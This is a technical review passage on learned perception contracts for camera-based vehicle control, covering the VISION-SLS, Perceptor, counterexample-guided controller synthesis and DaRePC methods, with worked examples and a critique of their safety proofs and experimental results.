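VISION-SLS, the method of Leeman and colleagues, uses the same kind of radius, but for planning. Its controller accounts for the error bound when it chooses a route, so it can avoid places where perception is poor.

LearnContract fits a center to a finished perception module, but here the researchers train the module to match a simple center. They pass each image through DINOv2, a general-purpose pretrained vision network, and train a small network to compress the result into a few numbers. They also learn a linear function of the true state at the same time, and train the network so that its outputs are close to the function's values. The training favors functions whose values over several steps can be used to recover the state. For a simulated car in a parking lot, the network outputs three numbers, each a mixture of position and heading.

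The calibration starts from residuals r_i, the largest difference between the compressed image and the linear function. It then fits a polynomial b(x) that should lie above them, by minimizing

Σ b(x_i) + μ · Σ ξ_i + γ‖β‖², subject to b(x_i) ≥ r_i − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

where ξ_i is the amount by which the polynomial falls short at sample i, and β contains its coefficients. This is quantile regression in another form. At the minimum, ξ_i is r_i − b(x_i) if that is positive and zero otherwise. Apart from the last term, which keeps the polynomial smooth, and a constant, the sum is then the quantile loss at level q = 1 − 1/μ, multiplied by μ. Setting μ = 10 leaves about a tenth of the residuals above the bound, and μ = 100 leaves about a hundredth.

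In the parking lot, the bound is a cubic polynomial in the car's two position coordinates, with ten coefficients. Leeman and colleagues tested it on 500 random states. It covered 91.4 percent of the errors after calibration with 50 images, 97.4 percent with 250, and 99 percent with either 500 or 1,500. A plateau below 100 percent is expected with this fit, because more data bring the coverage closer to 1 − 1/μ, not to 1. When conditions change, engineers can refit the bound with a small number of images and without retraining the network.

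An almost opaque patch covers the middle of the overhead camera's picture, and the bound is large there. VISION-SLS plans a route around the patch, while a comparison controller that plans as if perception were perfect drives through it. VISION-SLS violated a constraint in 1.6 percent of 750 simulated runs, compared with 6.5 percent for the comparison controller. For a simulated quadrotor, neither controller violated a constraint.

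In the 1.6 percent of runs, some assumption of the safety proof must have failed. It may have been the error bound. If the bound failed independently in 1 percent of the states along a 30-step route, about a quarter of all runs would contain at least one such failure. The cause may also be the linearization of the dynamics, because the proof includes a term for the linearization error that the implementation omits. The published results don't separate the two causes.

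The hardware test doesn't settle this either, because it used a constant error bound. A small wheeled robot reached its goal in an office in all three runs, and the bound covered 99.8 percent of the errors on its route.

### Inverse contracts

Because an inverse contract maps an estimate to a set of possible true values, a controller can use it while the vehicle is moving.

Sun and colleagues learned a perception contract for a quadcopter landing on a pad. The quadcopter knows its own position from a motion-capture system and estimates the pad's position from a printed marker. Most of the error arises because the camera and the motion-capture system are not synchronized. A network with two hidden layers takes the quadcopter's state and the estimate and returns an ellipsoid, described by three numbers for the center and nine for the shape. The training loss penalizes true positions outside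 the ellipsoid. It also penalizes large ellipsoids, because one that filled the room would always contain the true position.

The researchers trained it on 5,000 measurements. They report that the ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19 percent of the tests, with about 300 measurements per test. One miss in 300 would be 0.33 percent, so the 0.19 percent figure must come from more than 300 measurements. When they increased the camera's delay step by step without retraining, the miss rate rose to 0.93, 2.05, 4.07 and 11.05 percent.

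A theorem in the paper bounds the miss rate for new data, but the bound is probably too loose to be useful here, so the evidence for the inverse contract comes from the test. One term of the bound is (12/α) · L · √(p/N), where p is the number of network parameters, N is the number of samples, α is a constant of the training loss, and L measures how sensitive the result is to the parameters. With roughly 11,000 parameters and 5,000 samples, this term alone exceeds 1 unless L is below about 6 percent of α.

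To land, the quadcopter computes the ellipsoid and checks whether it fits in a 10 by 10 by 5 cm box. If it does, the quadcopter flies there and switches off its motors. If not, it moves closer and measures again. It landed correctly in 10 of 10 attempts, while a version that always acted on its first measurement succeeded once. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because a simple rule such as measuring twice might also have beaten the baseline. But the quadcopter did identify which measurements were unreliable, which it could not have done with a fixed error bound.

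In their cruise-control experiments, Miao and colleagues learned the preimage M⁻¹(z), which contains every state x with z in M(x), directly from 5,000 pairs of state and estimate instead of computing it from a contract. The pairs came from three hours of simulated driving. They used a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, so querying it repeatedly with the same estimate returns a cloud of possible states. The controller then acts on the riskiest state in the cloud. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the cloud includes the true state, but on new data it did in 91.2 percent of cases.

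The 54 test scenarios combine three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The car was safe in all of them with true values. With camera perception it was unsafe in 45, all of which had fog or rain, and the correction made 33 of those safe. The corrected drives took on average 2.8 percent longer than drives with true values. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to the conformance violations in their logs, where the true state was outside the cloud.

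That explanation is incomplete. The success rate depended strongly on the steering controller:

| Steering controller | Unsafe scenarios made safe |
|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit, which aims at a point ahead on the path | 6 of 15 |
| Stanley | 12 of 15 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 of 15 |

The roads, the weather and the perception module were the same for all three. At a miss rate of nearly 9 percent, drives with hundreds of images should contain dozens of misses, including the 33 drives that ended safely. So a miss seems to be necessary for a failure but far from sufficient, and the controller strongly influences which misses do harm.

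### Given the state or given the estimate

A set-valued map can cover most estimates in each state without covering most states for each estimate. Suppose the car is in the center of the lane in 900 images and at the edge in 100, and the module reports the wrong position in 10 percent of each group. A map that pairs each position with only the correct report covers 90 percent of the estimates in each state, but it covers the true state for only 90 of the 180 images reported as "edge".

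| True state | Estimate "center" | Estimate "edge" |
|---|---|---|
| center | 810 | 90 |
| edge | 10 | 90 |

Suppose M(x) contains only the correct estimate. It then covers 90 percent of the estimates in each of the two states, and the preimage of each estimate contains only the state that the estimate names. When the estimate is "edge", that state is the true one in only 90 of 180 images, or 50 percent.

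Suppose an inverse contract returns only the center for the estimate "center", and both states for the estimate "edge". The returned set contains the true state in 98.8 percent of the images with the estimate "center" and in all images with the estimate "edge". All ten misses occur when the car is at the edge and the controller receives the estimate "center". The miss rate is therefore 10 percent at the edge, which is the dangerous state, although it is only 1 percent overall.

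Inverse coverage also depends on how the car drives. Suppose a worse controller leaves the car at the edge half the time. The module is still right in 90 percent of the images in each state, so the rates for M don't change. But when the module estimates "center", the car is now at the center in 90 percent of cases, down from 98.8 percent. An inverse contract fitted under a good controller can therefore lose coverage under a worse one, even if the camera, the network and the weather stay the same.

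The difference disappears when conformance is complete, since M⁻¹(z) then always contains the true state.

### Two radii for the same state

When the car is at an offset of 0.9 m and points straight ahead, the largest safe radius around an unbiased center is 0.142 if V must not rise. Suppose that 91 percent of the module's estimates lie within 0.20 of the center. The method of Hsieh and colleagues returns a radius just under 0.142, which is safe but contains fewer than 91 percent of the estimates. LearnContract returns 0.20, which contains 91 percent but includes unsafe estimates. If 91 percent of the estimates lay within 0.10, any radius from 0.10 up to 0.142 would be safe and contain at least 91 percent of them, so the choice of method would hardly matter.

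LearnContract guarantees a chosen conformance rate on the data used for the fit, but the rate on new data can be lower. It does not guarantee correctness, which is harder to achieve at a higher target rate because the balls grow. Engineers can always make the safety check easier by lowering the target, as the 70 percent target for the drone illustrates. With a target near zero, the check would be close to one that assumes perfect perception.

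## Correcting a candidate contract with counterexamples

If an unsafe estimate lies closer to a ball's center than some recorded estimates, no radius can include all the recorded estimates and exclude the unsafe one. Astorga and colleagues instead change the shape of the set. Their program, Perceptor, fits a contract to the recorded estimates, searches it for an unsafe estimate, adds that estimate to the data as an example to reject, and fits the contract again.

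### Learner and checker

The method is a form of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which computer scientists mostly use to generate programs. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes it as a dialogue between a learner and an oracle. The learner proposes a candidate, and the oracle either confirms that the candidate meets the specification or returns an example on which it fails. In Perceptor, the candidate is a contract, the specification is correctness, and the oracle, or checker, is an optimization solver.

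Here the candidate has to agree with every example. Jha and Seshia contrast this with ordinary machine learning, which tolerates noisy data and some misclassified examples.

A one-dimensional toy example shows how the loop works. A vehicle is y meters left of center and must stay within 1 m of it. The camera's estimate of y is z. At each step the controller moves the vehicle right by half of z, or left if z is negative, up to a maximum of 20 cm. The example covers the region from y = 0.8 to y = 1 m, and the contract depends only on the error e = z − y. Positive errors are harmless because the vehicle moves toward the center. But at y = 1 m, any negative z pushes the vehicle over the limit, so an error below −1 m is unsafe somewhere in the region.

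The learner has no access to this limit. It starts with three recorded errors, −0.4, −0.1 and 0.2, all safe, and puts its threshold halfway between the closest safe and unsafe examples.

| Round | Proposed contract | Counterexample from the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept every error | y = 1, z = −2 (e = −3), which moves the vehicle to 1.2 m |
| 2 | accept e ≥ −1.7 | y = 1, z = −0.6 (e = −1.6), which moves the vehicle to 1.2 m |
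| 3 | accept e ≥ −1.0 | none |

In the first round the data contain nothing to reject, so the simplest contract that agrees with them accepts everything. The counterexamples are estimates that no camera has produced, and finding them takes no new images. The result depends on which counterexamples the checker returns. If it had returned e = −1.2 in the second round, the next threshold would have been −0.8, which is also correct but rejects some harmless errors. The loop stops at the first correct contract, which is usually not the largest correct one.

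### Labeling the recorded pairs

For the lane-keeping car, Perceptor uses 24,144 pairs of true values and estimates from simulated images. Before the loop starts, the Gurobi solver labels each pair safe or unsafe. A pair is safe only if the estimate preserves the invariant at every speed the car may have, so the labels for a fixed speed differ from those for a range of speeds.

Astorga and colleagues divide the states into 40 regions and learn a separate contract for each. They describe only one region in detail, and its bounds are consistent with a grid of four offset intervals by ten heading intervals, where each cell measures 0.6 m by 3° and has about 600 images. They call a region safe if all its recorded pairs are safe. In the other regions, the contract has to accept the safe pairs and reject the unsafe ones.

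### Features

The learner builds its contract from yes-or-no questions about features, which are simple combinations of the true values and the estimates. One version of Perceptor starts from two base features, the error in distance and the error in heading difference. The other starts from the true distance, the true heading difference and the two estimates. Perceptor then adds sums and differences such as x + y and x − y, called octagonal features because bounds on x, y, x + y and x − y outline an octagon. With two base features, this gives eight features in all.

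Using only the two estimation errors as base features makes the search space smaller, but it can rule out every solution. Suppose a car is aligned with the lane, and the relaxed invariant with ρ = 1.0 lets V rise to at most 1.0. The distance estimate is correct, but the estimated heading difference is 0.3 rad too high. At an offset of 0.6 m this error is safe, because no estimate can raise V to 1.0 in one step. At 1.2 m it is unsafe, because the limit on the heading error there is 0.19 rad. Both offsets are in the same region, so a contract based on errors alone must accept both cases or neither. If the data includes the safe case, no such contract can solve the task. A contract with four base features can accept the case at 0.6 m and reject the one at 1.2 m.

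### An exact decision tree

The learner is a version of ID3, a 1986 algorithm for building decision trees. At each node, it picks the feature and threshold that best separate safe from unsafe examples, splits the examples accordingly, and continues with each part. Garg, Neider and colleagues, in *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*, explain the measure it uses. A group with p safe and n unsafe examples has the entropy

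H = −(p/(p+n)) · log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) · log₂(n/(p+n))

which is 0 if all examples have the same label and 1 if half are safe. The information gain of a split is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, weighted by group size. Suppose a threshold divides eight safe and eight unsafe examples into a group with all eight safe ones and two unsafe ones, and a group with the other six unsafe ones. The entropy falls from 1 to (10/16) · 0.72 = 0.45, a gain of 0.55. The algorithm takes the split with the largest gain and never revises it, which makes it fast but doesn't guarantee the smallest tree.

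Ordinary tree learners stop when a group is mostly pure, or prune the tree afterward, to avoid overfitting. Perceptor's learner keeps splitting until every group is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Garg and colleagues omit pruning for the same reason in their tool for finding program invariants, where a tree that is even slightly inconsistent with the examples is useless. They point out that an exact tree always exists if every variable is available as a feature, since in the worst case each example gets its own leaf.

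Overfitting is a greater risk for Perceptor than for the program-invariant tool, whose checker can return both examples that the candidate wrongly rejects and examples that it wrongly accepts. Perceptor's checker can return only wrongly accepted examples, because finding out that a contract rejects estimates the camera will produce in the future would require future images.

### What the solver has to decide

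A contract PC is correct if this implication holds for all values of its variables:

PC(p, z) and Inv before the action and u = g(z) ⇒ Inv after the action

Here p is the true value, z the estimate and u the controller's action. Inv covers all variables of the vehicle, including hidden ones such as speed. Gurobi looks for an exception. For the car, it searches for y, θ, d and ψ, and for v if the speed varies, such that

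- the state (y, θ) lies in the region,
- the contract accepts the estimate (d, ψ) in that state,
- the next state follows from the Stanley controller and the bicycle model, and
- V in the next state exceeds max(V, ρ).

If there is no solution, the contract is correct. Otherwise, Perceptor labels the true value and estimate from each solution as unsafe and adds the pair to the learner's examples.

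Hsieh and colleagues need only one such optimization per cell to determine a ball's radius. Perceptor is much slower because it has to call the solver again after every change to the tree.

### Reading a learned contract

One of Perceptor's trees is the earlier if-then formula for cars that are 0.6 to 1.2 m left of center and point 0.10 to 0.16 rad toward it. The formula is easier to read in terms of the error in distance, e₁ = y + d, and the error in heading difference, e₂ = θ + ψ. If e₁ is positive, the car appears closer to the center than it is, and if e₂ is positive, it appears to point further to the right than it does. Either error makes the controller steer less to the right than it should.

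The tree first adds the two errors, which mixes meters and radians. If the sum is below 0.163, it accepts the estimate as long as e₂ is below 0.132 rad, or 7.6°. If the sum is 0.415 or more, it rejects the estimate. In between, it accepts the estimate only if ψ is at most y + θ − 0.859. For a car at 1.2 m that points 0.10 rad back, e₂ can be at most 0.141. At 1.0 m with the same heading, e₂ must be −0.059 or lower, so the heading estimate has to err in the safe direction.

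The contract sets no lower limit on either error, so it is unbounded in the harmless direction, like the tolerable set and unlike a ball.

The example is small enough to check by hand. In this region, only steering too far left can violate the invariant, so checking the largest steering angle that the tree permits is enough. The critical case is a car at 1.2 m that points 0.10 rad back, with the estimate (−0.926, 0.241). At 2.8 m/s, the controller steers 0.093 rad to the left, and V falls from 1.2042 to 1.2026. At 3.0 m/s, V still falls, but only by 0.0002. The tree is therefore correct throughout its region for all speeds from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, under the relaxed invariant with ρ = 1.0.

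The tree would not be correct under the strict invariant, where V may never rise. At y = 0.6 and θ = −0.10, it accepts the estimate (−0.58, 0.23), which raises V from 0.608 to 0.612. Under the relaxed invariant, every estimate is harmless at that offset, but the tree rejects many of them because they weren't among the recorded pairs.

The features are described as octagonal, which means each combines at most two base features, but y + θ − ψ combines three, so the program evidently also forms longer sums.

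### How often the search succeeds

Astorga and colleagues ran six experiments on the car with the same images. The table gives the number of regions in which Perceptor found a contract, followed by the average time and number of rounds per region.

| Speed and invariant | Base features | Safe regions | Other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m/s, strict | 2 | 18 of 22 (577 s, 15.8 rounds) | 13 of 18 (378 s, 11.2 rounds) |
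| 2.8 m/s, strict | 4 | 19 of 22 (1,035 s, 31.0 rounds) | 12 of 18 (962 s, 29.0 rounds) |
| 2.8 m/s, relaxed | 2 | 30 of 30 (72 s, 5.7 rounds) | 8 of 10 (175 s, 10.5 rounds) |
| 2.8 m/s, relaxed | 4 | 26 of 30 (97 s, 8.3 rounds) | 7 of 10 (100 s, 11.4 rounds) |
| 2.5–3.0 m/s, relaxed | 2 | 28 of 30 (252 s, 9.5 rounds) | 8 of 10 (664 s, 27.5 rounds) |
| 2.5–3.0 m/s, relaxed | 4 | 30 of 30 (321 s, 14.9 rounds) | 10 of 10 (872 s, 29.5 rounds) |

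Perceptor succeeded in 209 of 240 attempts, or 87 percent. According to the paper's text, the four-feature version solved all 30 safe regions at both speed settings, but the results table shows 26 at the fixed speed. A later comparison lists 33 solved regions for that setting, which matches 26 plus 7. The times appear to be averages over solved regions only, so they don't show how long the unsuccessful searches took.

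Perceptor can fail to find a contract even when one exists. The four-feature version solved all 30 safe regions when the speed varied from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, but only 26 when it was fixed at 2.8 m/s. A contract that is correct over the whole range is also correct at 2.8 m/s. Any region that is safe over the whole range is also safe at 2.8 m/s, and since both experiments have 30 safe regions, they must be the same ones. The variable-speed contracts therefore also solve the four regions where the fixed-speed search failed.

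With two base features, some failures may be unavoidable. The clearest evidence comes from the second case study, a farm robot that follows rows of corn. Using 7,733 pairs in 25 regions, the two-feature and four-feature versions both solved all 14 safe regions, in under 5 seconds on average. In the other 11 regions, the two-feature version found 4 contracts, while the four-feature version found all 11, taking an average of 46 rounds and more than 18 minutes for each.

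The finished trees are small. Astorga and colleagues report the number of paths in each tree, with a minimum of one. They must be counting only paths that end in acceptance, since a tree that rejects anything has at least two leaves. In the robot's safe regions, every four-feature contract has one such path. A single path is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold, so it describes a convex set. The advantage over balls in these regions must therefore come from flat sides that follow the boundary of the tolerable set and from having no limit in harmless directions, not from covering several separate clusters of estimates. The strict invariant for the car required more complicated sets, with up to 11 paths.

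### Trees and balls on the same task

Astorga and colleagues also ran Hsieh and colleagues' method on the car, with the relaxed invariant and a speed of 2.8 m/s. They measured the share of safe training pairs that each kind of contract includes.

| | Tree, 2 base features | Tree, 4 base features | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 93.7 s | 97.6 s | 5.3 s |
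| Safe pairs included, safe regions | 100% | 99.98% | 94.7% |
| Safe pairs included, worst safe region | 100% | 99.6% | 64.2% |
| Safe pairs included, other regions | 100% | 100% | 50.9% |
| Safe pairs included, worst other region | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The figures for trees follow from the algorithm, because an exact learner that finds a contract includes every safe training pair. Astorga and colleagues attribute the missing fraction of a percent to numerical errors in the labels. The figures for balls are more informative. In safe regions, a ball usually includes nearly all the data and takes about a twentieth as long as a tree. In regions where the module sometimes fails badly, a ball includes only half of the safe pairs on average, and in one region it includes none.

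The averages for trees exclude regions without a tree. If these regions counted as zero, the four-feature version would include about 87 percent of the safe pairs in safe regions, fewer than the balls. In the other regions, the trees would still include more than the balls, with 80 and 70 percent. The comparison may also use different data for trees and balls. The trees' average times match those of the main experiment, which used images of three road types, while Astorga and colleagues collected images of a single road scenario for the balls.

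Engineers can use the union of the ball and the tree's set. If each contains only safe estimates, so does their union. Using the union would fill the gaps where the search for a tree failed, and it could only raise the conformance rate elsewhere.

### Contracts accepted without a proof

Gurobi approximates sines and arctangents and calculates with rounded numbers, so it sometimes returns a spurious counterexample, a pair that the contract already rejects. Perceptor therefore checks every returned pair with Z3, a solver for logical formulas. It accepts the contract if all the counterexamples are spurious and continues the loop otherwise.

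Astorga and colleagues acknowledge that in these cases they have not technically proved the contract safe. Z3 has confirmed that the returned pairs are not real counterexamples, but it hasn't searched for others. They don't report how many contracts Perceptor accepted in this way. The approximations could in principle also lead Gurobi to find no solution when a real counterexample exists. Mitra and colleagues' statement that such contracts always satisfy correctness is therefore too strong for Perceptor.

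The errors are probably tiny and close to the boundary of the contract, and the example tree passes when checked by hand. But V falls by only 0.0002 in the worst case in that check, so the margin for error can be small. The CBMC check that Hsieh and colleagues ran on their balls would also work for the trees, since each tree is a few nested if-statements.

### No guarantee of termination

Jha and Seshia explain that the loop must end if there are finitely many candidates, because each counterexample eliminates at least one. Perceptor's thresholds are real numbers, so it has infinitely many candidates and might never finish.

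To see how, suppose that in the toy example one recorded error is exactly −1.0, the last safe value, and the first counterexample is again −3. The learner sets the threshold to −2, and the checker returns −2 as a counterexample. The learner moves the threshold to −1.5, and the checker returns −1.5. The gap between the threshold and −1.0 halves every round but never closes, although the correct contract, e ≥ −1.0, is available the whole time. With a solver accurate to within a millionth, the process would stop after about 20 rounds, when the solver could no longer distinguish the threshold from the true limit. The resulting contract would be wrong by less than a micrometer and would have no proof.

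Jha and Seshia prove that, in their general model of program synthesis, a checker that always returns the smallest counterexample doesn't expand which programs a learner can eventually find. For a finite set of candidates, they also give a lower bound on the number of counterexamples needed, based on how many well-chosen examples it takes to single out one candidate. In Perceptor's experiments on the car, the longest successful search took 141 rounds.

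### Where the module violates its own contract

In a region with unsafe pairs, Perceptor is designed to learn a contract that excludes them. The module returned the estimates in those pairs, so it doesn't conform to the contract there. This is worse than the usual uncertainty about untested images, because the premise of the safety theorem is already false on the training data. Under the relaxed invariant at 2.8 m/s, this happens in 10 of the 40 regions. The proof is meant to hold for cars that start anywhere on the grid, including in those regions.

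More rounds or better features can't help, since no correct contract may contain an unsafe estimate. The contract is still useful in such a region because it describes which estimates are harmless. But to make the car provably safe, engineers have to change something else, such as the network, the controller, the invariant or the conditions under which the car may drive.

### Correcting the controller too

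Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, change the controller. They also maintain a simple model that maps each state to a set of possible estimates. Their counterexamples are simulated runs, with the real perception module in the loop, that end in a safety violation. The model has to include the estimates from these runs, whereas a counterexample in Perceptor is an imagined estimate that the contract has to exclude. Including the new estimates changes the set of expected errors, which the controller then has to handle.

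The loop begins with a model that assumes perfect perception.

1. A search program looks for controller settings that are safe for every error the model allows.
2. VerifAI, a testing tool, simulates the vehicle with these settings and tries to make it fail. It uses earlier results to choose the next scenario.
3. If it finds failures, the method adds the recorded states and estimates to the data, fits a new error model, and returns to the first step.

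To fit the error model, the method sorts the data into clusters, draws the smallest box around the states in each cluster, and computes linear lower and upper bounds on that cluster's estimates. Where boxes overlap, the model allows the errors from every overlapping box. Outside all boxes, it treats the estimate as correct.

In the first case study, a car has to stay within 1 m of the lane center and, within 4 seconds, be nearly aligned and within 30 cm of the center. The controller steers by p₁ times the heading difference plus p₂ times the estimated distance, and only the distance comes from the camera. With the first settings, p₁ = −0.5 and p₂ = −0.8, VerifAI found failures that uniformly random tests had not. After 11 failed runs, the method arrived at p₁ = −3.93 and p₂ = −0.63, for which VerifAI found no failure. This change reduced the weight of the unreliable distance relative to the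 heading by a factor of ten. Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia report on a poster with the same title that the method took five iterations to reach these settings.

The second case study is a car that has to brake for traffic cones without being hit from behind. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones. Above a threshold p₁, the controller ignores the estimate and only slows the car to a moderate speed p₂. Below the threshold, it uses the estimate to calculate how hard to brake. The first threshold was 25 m, but the network sometimes estimated less than that when the cones were much further away, and the car braked so early that the one behind ran into it. In the second iteration, the few remaining failures all involved a broken-down car of nearly the same color as the cones. The third iteration lowered the threshold to 16.5 m and raised p₂ from 7.02 to 7.6 m/s, and VerifAI found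 no more failures. The final error model, fitted to 40 counterexamples, also shows that the network may miss the cones entirely beyond 35.2 m.

The search for failures covers the camera, the network and the vehicle together, which Perceptor's solver can't do. But Ghosh and colleagues stop the search after a fixed number of simulations, and they note that finding no counterexample doesn't guarantee safety. Their error model also doesn't conform in the sense of a perception contract, because it contains errors only from failed runs and assumes perfect perception in states that those runs never visited.

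The two methods could complement each other. Simulated failures can show which errors the controller must learn to tolerate, and Perceptor can then search for a contract that includes them. Changing the controller changes which estimates are safe, so Perceptor would have to relabel the recorded pairs and repeat the search. It would not need new images, because the existing ones came from sampled states rather than from runs with the old controller.

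## Narrowing the starting states and operating conditions until a contract proves safety

When a safety check fails, Perceptor changes the shape of the contract, and Ghosh and colleagues change the controller. DaRePC (data and requirement guided perception contract), an algorithm Li and colleagues published in 2023, instead reduces what the contract has to cover. It divides the starting states into smaller sets, discards the operating conditions in which perception is least accurate, and refits the contract to the remaining conditions. If it succeeds, its output includes the range of conditions in which the vehicle may operate.

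### The DaRePC loop

DaRePC takes as input a set of starting states X0, a range of operating conditions E and a requirement R that specifies a permitted region R(t) for each time t. It also needs a nominal condition e_d, such as clear daylight, in which at least one starting state leads to a safe run. The algorithm never discards e_d.

1. Fit a contract M to all of E with LearnContract, and put X0 in a queue.
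2. Take a set X_c from the queue and compute its reachable set at each time, with M in place of perception.
3. If the reachable set lies entirely outside R(t) at some time, stop and return X_c and E as a counterexample.
4. If it lies partly outside at some time, split X_c in two and put both halves in the queue. Then remove some conditions from E and fit M again.
5. If it lies inside R(t) at every time, go on to the next set in the queue.
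6. When the queue is empty, return M and E.

A partial overlap with the forbidden region is inconclusive. But if the reachable set at some time lies entirely in that region and M conforms, every real run from X_c breaks the requirement at that time, in every condition still in E. Restricting the vehicle to better weather wouldn't help, because E always includes e_d.

In a small example of the loop, a vehicle starts 20 to 100 cm left of a center line, and at each step the controller moves it right by half the estimated offset. The vehicle must be within 60 cm of the line after one step and within 35 cm after two. The contract allows any estimate within a fixed radius of the true offset. That radius is 40 cm for all operating conditions, 25 cm once the worst conditions are removed, and 12 cm after a second removal. Figures in the table are in centimeters, and negative numbers are to the right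 of the line.

| Round | Starting set | Radius | After one step | After two steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | 40 | −10 to 70 | −25 to 55 | partly outside |
| 2 | 20 to 60 | 25 | −2.5 to 42.5 | −13.8 to 33.8 | inside |
| 3 | 60 to 100 | 25 | 17.5 to 62.5 | −3.8 to 43.8 | partly outside |
| 4 | 60 to 80 | 12 | 24 to 46 | 6 to 29 | inside |
| 5 | 80 to 100 | 12 | 34 to 56 | 11 to 34 | inside |

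The splits weren't necessary here, since the undivided set also passes with a radius of 12 cm. For a real aircraft they help, because reachability software over-approximates less when it starts from a smaller set. Splitting is also the only way to isolate a counterexample. Suppose the limit after one step were 45 cm. A vehicle that starts at 100 cm would fail even with perfect perception, which takes it only to 50 cm. But the set reachable from starting offsets of 20 to 100 cm would always lie partly inside the limit, however small the radius. With starting offsets of 95 to 100 cm and a radius of 2 cm, the vehicle would end up between 46.5 and 51 cm, entirely outside the limit, so DaRePC would return that starting set as a counterexample.

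DaRePC removes conditions in which the estimates are far from the true states. This criterion is crude because it treats errors toward the safe side the same as errors toward the dangerous side. DaRePC also removes conditions every time it splits a set, so it may discard some when the split alone would have been enough. Trying the split first would take more computing time but might preserve more of the conditions.

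### Starting sets cleared early

The soundness theorem for DaRePC states that the returned contract is correct for all of X0. In the example, however, the algorithm found the set from 20 to 60 cm safe using a contract with a radius of 25 cm, and did not check it again for the returned contract, which has a radius of 12 cm. The earlier result still holds because the returned contract allows only estimates that the earlier one also allowed. For the theorem to hold in general, the new set of estimates must lie inside the old one in every reachable state.

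Removing operating conditions can make LearnContract produce a contract that allows errors it previously excluded. Suppose that, for one state, the error in the estimate is −12 cm in five low-sun conditions, +10 cm in four other conditions, and zero in a tenth. The average error is −2 cm, and a radius of 12 cm around it covers all ten, so the contract allows errors from −14 to 10 cm. Without the low-sun conditions, the average and the radius are both 8 cm, so the contract allows errors from 0 to 16 cm. The radius is a third smaller, but the contract now allows errors between 10 and 16 cm that it excluded before.

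Suppose that starting set A is safe for errors from −15 to 12 cm and starting set B is safe for errors from −5 to 20 cm. A passes with the old contract, but B fails. DaRePC splits B, drops the low-sun conditions and refits the contract, and both halves of B pass with the new contract. DaRePC then returns the new contract as correct for both A and B, although a vehicle that starts in A and receives an error of 16 cm would be unsafe.

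The appendix doesn't close this gap. It proves that a perception contract makes the real system safe, that the sampling formula is valid, that the reachable sets converge, and that the algorithm terminates. The termination proof cites the soundness theorem, which has no proof. The assumption that contracts converge as the conditions narrow doesn't close the gap either, since a sequence of sets can converge to a point without each set lying inside the previous one.

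Li and colleagues did observe nesting in data. They collected 80,000 samples for the landing aircraft, removed conditions over six rounds, and compared the contracts after zero, three and six rounds. Each later contract lay inside the earlier ones, and all three contained the estimate for nominal conditions. But these contracts came from one pool of samples, whereas LearnContract as written draws new samples every time. Random differences between samples could make a new contract extend slightly outside the previous one, especially after a single round that removes few conditions.

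The gap affects the returned contract more than the vehicle's safety. The remaining conditions are a subset of the earlier ones, so a contract that conformed over the earlier range also conforms over the smaller one. The old contract therefore proves safety for a vehicle that starts in A, and the new contract does so for one that starts in B. In the example, the real module's errors in the remaining conditions are only 0 or 10 cm, and a vehicle that starts in A stays safe with those errors. One could also return the intersection of all the contracts used, which is correct for every starting set and conforms if each contract does. If conformance is incomplete, the intersection may contain fewer of the estimates than any single contract. For example, if two contracts each contain 90 percent of the estimates in the remaining conditions, their intersection may contain only 80 percent.

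The simplest repair is to check all the pieces again with the final contract. Twelve splits leave thirteen pieces, so this would take thirteen reachability computations and no new images. Li and colleagues in effect do this check in their published case studies. For both the aircraft and the drone, they plot the reachable set from the whole starting set with the final contract, and it stays inside the required region, so neither result depends on the unproved step.

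### When the loop must stop

The completeness theorem states that DaRePC always ends, either with a correct contract or with a genuine counterexample. It rests on four assumptions.

- Every contract conforms fully.
- As the conditions narrow to e_d, the contract narrows to the single estimate that the module returns in e_d.
- As the starting set and the conditions narrow, the computed reachable set narrows to a single run.
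- The system satisfies or violates the requirement robustly, meaning with some margin. Either every run stays strictly inside the permitted region, or some run in nominal conditions leaves it by a positive distance.

The small example shows why a margin is needed. If the limit after one step were exactly 50 cm, a vehicle that starts at 100 cm would just meet it with perfect perception. Any positive radius would push the reachable set over the limit, but the reachable set from a piece containing that starting state would never lie entirely beyond it, so DaRePC would keep splitting forever. An engineer would hardly want to approve such a vehicle, so the assumption is not very restrictive.

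Satisfying the second assumption together with the first is harder. Even in a single lighting condition, a network's bias varies irregularly with the aircraft's position. A regression with a fixed number of coefficients can't reproduce every irregularity, so some residuals remain however much the conditions narrow. The radius must cover these residuals to maintain conformance, so it can't go to zero. The loop can still succeed if the remaining radius is small compared with the safety margin, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

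The published proof also considers one run at a time, but there are infinitely many starting states, and each might need a different number of splits. A standard argument can fill this gap in presentation. If the loop ran forever on a robustly safe system, it would produce an infinite chain of nested, ever smaller pieces that shrink to a single starting state. The reachable sets would shrink to the run from that state. That run has finitely many time steps and stays strictly inside the permitted region at each one, so some piece in the chain would pass the check and not be split again, which contradicts the chain being infinite.

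Completeness is a weak guarantee here. DaRePC can satisfy the theorem even if it shrinks E to a tiny neighborhood of e_d, and the theorem doesn't prove that the discarded conditions are unsafe.

### Landing an aircraft by camera

The main case study is a simulated fixed-wing aircraft that has to land without radio guidance from the ground. Its 2.3 km approach starts at an altitude of 120 m and follows a 3° slope at 10 m/s, which is slower than most light airplanes can fly. At each moment, the aircraft must be inside a required box. If it leaves the box, it has to break off the landing and go around, which is expensive but isn't a crash.

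The perception system first uses a U-Net, a neural network that labels images pixel by pixel, to find key points of the runway in the camera image. It then uses a geometric algorithm called perspective-n-point to calculate the camera's position and direction from the known positions of these points on the ground. The two angles in the estimate are the yaw (the compass direction of the nose) and the pitch (its angle up or down). The sixth state variable, the speed, doesn't come from the camera.

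The equations of motion in the paper's appendix can't be exactly those in the software. They omit speed from the rate of descent, so the aircraft would lose only 12 m of altitude during the 230-second approach.

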